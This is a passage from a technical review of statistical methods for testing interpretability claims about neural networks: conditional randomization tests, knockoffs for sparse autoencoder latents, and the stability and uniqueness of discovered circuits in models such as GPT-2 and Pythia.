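These are worst-case limits. For the conditional randomization test, Berrett and colleagues show that, given enough draws, some statistic comes arbitrarily close to the limit at some level α. A simple statistic such as a correlation will usually be less sensitive to errors in the distribution. In their simulations, the permutation test often produced far fewer false rejections than the randomization test, because it reuses the observed values instead of drawing new ones.

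Shah and Peters suggest a test that requires less knowledge. The tester predicts both Xⱼ and Y from the other variables and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The mean squared errors in estimating the two conditional means must have a product that shrinks faster than 1/n. The test can miss a dependence whose sign changes with the values of the other variables.

For knockoffs, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, measure the damage with a quantity that captures how easily the full data would let someone tell a null variable from its knockoff. It is a log-likelihood ratio summed over all observations, and it is zero if the assumed distribution is correct. For any ε, they prove that

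false discovery rate ≤ q × e^ε + the probability that the quantity exceeds ε for some null variable.

If the quantity never exceeds 0.1, a method with a target false discovery rate of 10% has an actual rate of at most 11%. If the quantity can reach 1, the limit is 27%. It is possible to construct a selection method that would be valid under the assumed distribution but whose false discovery rate rises nearly to the limit under the true one when ε is small. So a much lower limit can't hold for all methods, although a particular statistic may do better.

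### A recorded outcome and a recomputed one

Even with a perfect model of the activations, these methods show only whether an activation is associated with Y, given the other activations. The conditional randomization test, for example, changes the activation only in the data table, leaves Y as recorded, and never reruns the network. An ablation changes the activation inside the network and recomputes the output, so it shows how the activation affects the output.

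The two can disagree in either direction:

- Suppose an activation records whether a review contains the word "masterpiece", but no later layer reads it. If Y is a human reader's verdict on the film, the activation may well not be null, yet ablating it has no effect.
- Suppose two activations always agree and the network outputs the first. Ablating the first one changes the output, but both are null, because neither adds anything to the other.

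Using the network's own output as Y doesn't help. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, note that the output is a deterministic function of the variables, so any change in Xⱼ will alter it at least slightly. The null hypothesis is then false for every variable the network uses, however little. The argument holds only if Xⱼ can vary while the other variables stay the same. If it can't, the null hypothesis is automatically true. Sampling a token from the network's predictions would make Y random, but this only adds noise to probabilities that the tester can read directly.

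### When the other activations determine the one under test

Many activations in a network cannot vary independently of the others. An attention head computes its output from the residual stream, so the token embeddings and the activations of all earlier components determine that output exactly. A head's attention weights for one position sum to 1, so any one of them can be calculated from the rest.

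Suppose the other variables completely determine Xⱼ. Every draw in the conditional randomization test then returns the original value, so the statistic never changes. All K repetitions count towards b, and the p-value is (K + 1)/(K + 1) = 1.

The knockoff filter fails in a similar way. The swap requirement means the knockoff must have the same relationship to the other variables as Xⱼ has, so it also equals g of those variables and is identical to Xⱼ. Swapping two identical columns leaves Wⱼ unchanged, but the swap must also reverse its sign. Wⱼ must therefore be zero, and the filter never selects the variable. Both methods remain valid because they make no false discoveries here, but they have no power.

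In an example from Candès and colleagues, Y depends on X₁ + X₂, and a third variable, X₃, equals X₁ − X₂. Any two of the X variables determine the third, so all three are null, although X₁ and X₂ together carry all the available information about Y. If X₃ contains any independent noise, however small, X₁ and X₂ are no longer null.

They would still be hard to detect, because near-redundancy also greatly reduces power. If two variables with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.99, the largest s that works for both is 0.02, and each knockoff has a correlation of 0.98 with its original. The simplest construction of Gaussian knockoffs uses the same s for every variable, so a single pair like this makes every knockoff a near-copy of its original, even for variables unrelated to the pair. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very low power when there are many variables, and recommend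 choosing each sⱼ separately.

The tester can also leave variables out until the remaining ones no longer determine each other, for instance by including only the heads of one layer. But then a head may look informative only because it is correlated with a component that the tester left out.

### Burns and colleagues: rerunning the model

Burns and colleagues keep the structure of the randomization test but recompute the output. They test whether part of an input, such as a patch of an image, matters to a model's output on that input:

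1. Compute a statistic from the model's output on the original input.
2. Replace the chosen part with a draw from a counterfactual distribution Q, which may depend on the rest of the input.
3. Run the model on the altered input and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times and compute (b + 1)/(K + 1) as before.

This method is called the interpretability randomization test. A faster version, the one-shot feature test, replaces each part once, takes the difference between the original and new statistics, and applies the knockoff+ threshold to the differences.

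If Q is the true distribution of the chosen part given the rest of the input, the original value is another draw from Q. Across natural inputs, the randomization test will then reject at the 0.05 level at most 5% of the time, however heavily the model relies on that part. The test can reject more often than that only if Q differs from the true distribution.

The researchers' simulations show that the test detects unusual feature values rather than which features the model uses. Each feature comes from a normal distribution centred on 4 with probability 0.3, and otherwise from one centred on 0 (or, in the correlated version, on a combination of the earlier features). Q always draws from the second distribution. A neural network learns to add up the absolute values of 25 such features, so it uses all of them, but a feature counts as important on a given input only if its value came from the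 distribution centred on 4.

To test a head in a circuit, the tester could let Q be the distribution of the head's activations on ABC prompts, which lack the repeated name. A rejection would then mean that the head's activation on this IOI prompt produces a more extreme logit difference than its activations on ABC prompts do. This is in effect resample ablation with a p-value for each prompt.

With a target false discovery rate of 0.2, the one-sided tests gave these results, where the threshold model adds a weight for each pair of features that both exceed 3 in size:

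| Features | Model | Randomization test: false share / share found | One-shot test: false share / share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 / 0.979 | 0.212 / 0.962 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 / 0.716 | 0.142 / 0.611 |
| Independent | Threshold model | 0.002 / 0.393 | 0.006 / 0.836 |
| Correlated | Threshold model | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.073 / 0.025 |

The share of false discoveries exceeded the target only once, and only slightly. The randomization test also used too few draws for the threshold model. With K = 100, no p-value can be below 1/101, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to this model's 100 features at a level of 0.2, can reject a hypothesis only if at least five features have p-values at or near that minimum.

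The one-shot test's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. It requires the differences to be independent, and differences from the same input usually aren't. For independent inputs with at most N tested parts each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the false discovery rate is at most N times the target. They applied the test to 222 hand-picked patches in 50 photographs, with a target of 0.2, and it selected 72 patches. At least one photograph must have had five or more patches, so the bound on the false discovery rate was 100% or higher and therefore uninformative. In a second application, to a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the test selected about 4% of 95,518 words, including "terrible" and "wonderful".

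The results also depend on how realistic the replacements are. When a generative model painted over the airship in a picture, the classifier's probability for the right answer fell from 0.970 to 0.052. Painting over a patch of empty sky also lowered the probability to 0.811, and the test selected the sky as important. The researchers attribute the sky result to an unrealistic replacement, which is the image equivalent of an off-distribution activation.

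### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One proposed reason is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features. It is a small network, trained separately, with two parts:

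- An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, called latents.
- A decoder tries to reconstruct x from the latents.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one input, and those that stay nonzero often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a grammatical structure.

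With tens of thousands of latents, many will be correlated with any given property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to limit false discoveries of this kind. Enkhbayar ran Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative by people, and applied an existing autoencoder with 32,768 latents to the model's residual stream. Enkhbayar then kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made Gaussian knockoffs for them, and fitted a lasso-type classifier to all 1,024 columns. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the filter selected the 129 latents with W of at least 0.158.

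Choosing the 512 latents by their activation does not inflate the error rate, because the choice doesn't use the labels. However, it changes the hypothesis being tested to whether a latent adds information about the labels beyond the other 511. The test may therefore select a latent only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 that the study left out.

The paper says that the method makes no assumption of normality, but its knockoffs come from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated covariance. The latents are far from normal. One of the ten latents with the highest W is active on only 5.2% of sentences and is exactly zero on the rest. Its knockoff contains normal noise and is almost never exactly zero, so the two columns are easy to tell apart. The theorem of Barber and colleagues assumes that the true and assumed distributions allow the same values, so it doesn't bound the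 false discovery rate here.

The study also estimated the covariance from the same 4,096 sentences, whereas Barber and colleagues assume an estimate from separate data. *ARK* (Fan, Gao and Lv, 2023) proves that knockoffs can tolerate an estimate from the same data, but only as the sample size goes to infinity and when the relevant variables are a vanishing share of the total. In this study, the filter selected a quarter of the variables. *ARK* also shows how strict Barber and colleagues' theory is. If the features follow a t-distribution but the knockoffs are normal, their limit approaches the target only if the squared degrees of freedom far exceed the number of observations times the number of features or observations, whichever is smaller. For 4,096 sentences and 512 latents, the degrees of freedom must far exceed 1,400, at which point a t-distribution is almost indistinguishable from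 a normal one.

Even so, 10% or fewer of the selected latents may be false. Lasso coefficients summarise the data coarsely, and knockoffs have often been robust in simulations. The tester can check by keeping the real latents and generating artificial labels from, say, 50 known latents plus noise. Running the filter on many sets of such labels shows what fraction of its selections are false for latents with this distribution.

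The outcome is a human judgement of each sentence, and the classifier that predicts it is not part of Pythia. A selected latent therefore carries information about the human label that the other 511 latents lack. Enkhbayar describes the selected latents as computationally relevant but never changes a latent and reruns the model, so all 129 could be by-products that Pythia's later layers don't use. They are reasonable candidates for an ablation study that uses new sentences and measures the effect on Pythia's own output.

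The false discovery rate is the share of discoveries that are false, averaged over repeated experiments, and it does not limit the share in any one list. It therefore doesn't support the statement "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which researchers can report according to the paper. A procedure whose lists are entirely correct nine times out of ten and entirely false the tenth time would also have a rate of 10%. In the example with eight relevant heads, the rate was about 7%, yet at least 20% of the heads on every nonempty list were false positives.

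The other 75% of the latents may still carry information about sentiment, although the paper concludes that they don't. The filter may have missed some informative latents because it lacked power, and two latents that carry the same information can both be null.

A null latent is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one, and the knockoff filter uses the negative values to estimate how many of its selections are false. With 129 selections at a target of 0.1, up to 11 latents can have a W of −0.158 or lower, so a few strongly negative values are normal. The paper interprets the five lowest, which run from −0.445 to −0.297, as a sign that the latents are actively misleading, because their knockoffs did more to predict the label. But a knockoff has no information about the label that the original latents lack. The study drew its knockoffs with a single random seed. A tester could draw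 new ones several times, and if the signs change between draws, the negative values were accidents of the original draw.

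## Repeating the discovery: stability, redundancy and rival circuits

A tester can redraw knockoffs to see which selections depended on a single draw. Similarly, they can repeat the whole search for a circuit, and may find that many other circuits would also have passed the valid test that the first one passed.

Suppose two heads, A and B, each write the right answer to the output, and either is enough alone. A search that removes one component at a time tries A first, finds that the answer survives, and drops it. It then has to keep B. The resulting circuit is sufficient, but so is the one with A instead of B. Three questions need separate answers:

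- Does the same procedure return the same circuit on new data? Here it does, as long as it always tries A first.
- Do different circuits do equally well? Here they do.
- Does the network compensate when a part is missing? Here it does, because A still supplies the answer when the tester ablates B.

A perfectly stable search can therefore return a circuit that is not unique.

### Rerunning the search on resampled data

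*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats an edge's importance as the effect of ablating it with a paired counterfactual, averaged over all prompts of a task. A search estimates this average from a sample of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

The researchers drew 100 bootstrap datasets per task and repeated the search on each. They used EAP-IG, which approximates the effects of all edges from gradients instead of ablating them one by one. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means that they share 72% of their edges. Some of the individual results were:

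| Model | Task | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |

Some of the unstable circuits were also bad. A tester would have rejected the Llama circuits for IOI anyway, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how stable circuits that pass are. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is more relevant.

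Overlap was higher on freshly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But in these two experiments the Llama-3.2-1B circuits for IOI disagreed with the model on only 15% to 16% of prompts, so whatever made them match the model more closely may also have made them more stable.

The paper tentatively proposes a mean index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This threshold is much stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, whereas a 100-edge circuit can have 11 edges replaced and still pass. Several of the paper's IOI circuits had seven edges or fewer.

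An edge's effect also varies across prompts when it is computed exactly, by intervening on the model. When the researchers did this for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but edges with similar effects are hard to rank. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 1.02, and their effects vary independently with standard deviations of half their means. With 100 prompts, the estimated averages are in the wrong order 39% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to 0.3%. If the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit lies between the two edges, ranking them in the wrong order changes which one is included.

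The paper points out that this kind of instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, because more data can remove it.

The choice of method adds more variation. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found with different settings, 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at least once, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A tester can report how often each edge appears, but needs enough reruns. An edge that appears in three out of three reruns could still be missing from up to 63% of further reruns (at 95% confidence). To lower that limit to 5%, the edge must appear in 59 out of 59.

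### Better scores and separate templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduces some of this variance with a new score, CEAP. Both CEAP and the earlier EAP-IG move the input in small steps from the counterfactual to the original prompt. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, while CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change in that step.

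Suppose an activation contributes its own value to the output, up to a maximum of 8. It rises from 0 to 8 in the first step and from 8 to 10 in the second, so the gradient is 1 and then 0. EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, and CEAP gives 8 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 8, which is the true contribution.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by the effect of ablating each one, which EAP-IG does not always do. In tests on four models and three tasks, they ran each method on four samples of 1,000 prompts. Overall, the CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits and were about equally faithful.

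They trace the effect of rephrasing to the prompt templates. When they searched for a circuit on each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The circuits for IOI and greater-than also depended on the template, as did circuits in Pythia-160M. A search that pools templates therefore averages over prompts with different important edges, so its result depends on the mix of templates.

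The paper concludes that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable, since a task can have countless templates. Low overlap between templates does not establish this on its own, because circuits with different edges may do the same job. The paper does describe one functional difference, where a circuit found to encourage plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs when patched on another. Training with mostly zero weights, as Gao and colleagues did, increased the overlap between templates but also between different tasks, so it was not a clear remedy.

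### Stable circuits that serve every task

A search can also be highly stable because it keeps returning components that the model uses for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 examples in six tasks and five models. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits of two different tasks had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56, largely because they contained the same MLP layers. A different discovery method found circuits that overlapped by only 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task.

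Individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit. Stability figures therefore depend on the size of the units, and they need to be reported alongside the effect of ablating another task's units.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

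The strongest evidence that different circuits can do equally well comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues. In their task, the model reads five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

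| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Changing the band altered the circuit only slightly more than repeating the search within a band did. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same band. Yet circuits from repeated searches performed almost identically on each other's test data.

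These circuits are interchangeable on average, but a tester could not freely swap one for another, because accuracy depended on the direction of the swap. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

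The researchers also measured transfer by adding what they call band-specific edges to a core of edges common to all five conditions. The gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the circuit's own band. They define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but they seem to have added all the edges outside the core, many of which several bands share. In every model, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet elsewhere the paper describes edges found in only one condition as contributing almost nothing. The accuracies in the table are more direct evidence that the circuits transfer.

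### Keeping edges or keeping nodes

Rival circuits are easy to miss if the evaluation keeps more of the network than the circuit contains. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to head C. An edge-level evaluation gives B the original output of A and gives C a replacement for it. A source-level (or node-level) evaluation keeps every edge that leaves A, so C gets the original output too.

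In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was about 0.12 at edge level and 0.85 higher at source level. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 0.22. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost as good as a complete one under source-level evaluation.

However, the 85 points apply to the core, not to the circuits that the search returned. In Pythia-1.4B, the returned circuits already scored 0.88 at edge level, so keeping extra edges could add at most 12 points. Miller and colleagues' results for the IOI circuit also show that edge-level evaluation does not always give lower scores. A tester should evaluate the units that the claim names, and compare two circuits only at the same level.

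### Would the tests have noticed a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token indicated which rule applied. Under one rule the model had to copy from the prompt, and under the other it had to answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the later MLP layers did the reverse.

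In those six models, circuits from repeated searches on one rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and their accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.577 on the other rule. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms that use mostly different components. A partial difference inside a pretrained model would be harder to detect, and the control did not test that case.

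In the copying task, the researchers found that circuits had a significant accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on their own band in all five models. They attribute this advantage to the use of resampled activations because it was not significant with zero or mean ablation. This explanation is weak. Zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so no advantage could be detected there. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger, at 0.048 to 0.069, but too variable to be significant. The results are compatible with a small advantage. To claim that any advantage is negligible, the researchers would need an equivalence test with a tolerance fixed in advance.

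### Disjoint groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for rival circuits within a single group of neurons. Language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases the model then ranked the main character ("Simba") above the correct answer ("Scar"). Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

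Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, four to eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. These included 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak (a logit difference below 4) and 4 of the other 13. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

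Additive effects could produce this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts just below 3, any three neurons change the answer, so there are 220 minimal subsets, and four of them can be disjoint. If the difference starts just below 7, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap. Whether a circuit looks unique can therefore depend on how confident the model was, even if the neurons work in the same way.

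### When the network compensates

The effect of ablating a component understates its role if other components can compensate. Redundant components do the same job on a normal run, as A and B do. In self-repair, another component changes its behaviour only after the ablation, as the backup name movers do in the IOI task. In both cases, the minimality test can misclassify a useful edge as unnecessary.

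The tester can distinguish self-repair from existing duplication by recording B's output before and after ablating A. If B's contribution rises, the network is compensating for the loss of A. Holding B at its original activation prevents this compensation but does not remove an existing duplicate. To find duplicates, the tester has to ablate components together.

The same problem occurs within a single activation vector. Researchers often train a probe to read a variable from a layer, delete the probe's direction, and take a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model needs the variable. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained new probes after the deletion, and they read the variable as accurately as the original had.

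Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). Accuracy collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second. The layer still contains y in both cases, so the result shows which copy the model uses but not whether it needs y.

Jiang instead trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another on what remained, and continued until probes performed at chance or the number of deleted directions reached its limit. Jiang compared this with deleting the same number of random directions. In small models that track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, or that combine permutations, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture,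 compared with at most 4% for random directions.

Even this does not cleanly test necessity. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some runs deleted the maximum of 100 out of 128 directions, and a probe could still read the variable. The deleted directions may also carry other information that the model needs. And the method removes only what a linear probe can read. In one run the probes fell to chance, but the model still solved the task.

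### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani and colleagues address the first question, stability on new data. Their method reruns the search repeatedly, deleting each example with probability d in each rerun. It includes a component in the circuit if the share of reruns that select it is above a threshold τ, and rejects it if the share that reject it is above τ. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

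The guarantee covers up to r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where r is the largest whole number for which

dʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

To see why, suppose two datasets differ by r edits. With probability dʳ, a rerun deletes all the examples that differ, and the search then gets the same data from both. The share of reruns that select a component therefore differs between the datasets by at most 1 − dʳ. If the share is above τ for one dataset, it is above τ − (1 − dʳ) for the other, and that bound is at least 0.5.

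The default settings for images are d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1. At the same threshold, covering 59 edits requires a deletion rate of 99%, so each rerun uses only about 1% of the examples.

According to the theorem, the decision about a component stays the same after r edits, but the argument shows only that a majority of reruns would still match it. Suppose a search selects a component unless one particular prompt is in the data. When the original data lack that prompt, every rerun selects the component. After the tester adds it, only the 60% of reruns that delete it still select the component. That is a majority, but it is below the method's 95% threshold, so the method would now abstain.

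When components are redundant, abstaining can also leave the final circuit without a part it needs. If reruns choose head A half the time and head B the other half, the method abstains on both. The loss was large in Pythia-1.4B's copying circuits, where the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. The certified circuits for GPT-2 small, however, lost no accuracy.

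### What a tester can still claim

When many circuits pass, the tester can still claim that a given circuit is sufficient, for the stated prompts and replacement activations. Stronger claims need further evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The search reliably finds these edges | How often each edge appears across many reruns |
| Two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms | Each circuit fails on the other kind of prompt |
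| The behaviour needs this component | The behaviour fails without the component and whatever can replace it |
| This is the only sufficient circuit | A search that rules out every alternative |

The last is out of reach for language models unless the tester limits the alternatives, for instance to sets of a few heads.

The tester can often make a claim about what the passing circuits have in common. For example, the core of the copying circuits contained a disproportionate share of previous token heads and, in the larger models, of induction heads, which fits the standard account of how transformers copy. The tester can challenge such a claim by barring these heads and repeating the search. If the search finds another circuit that passes, using these heads is only one way to do the task. If it finds none, the claim is stronger, but only to the extent that the search could have found alternatives.
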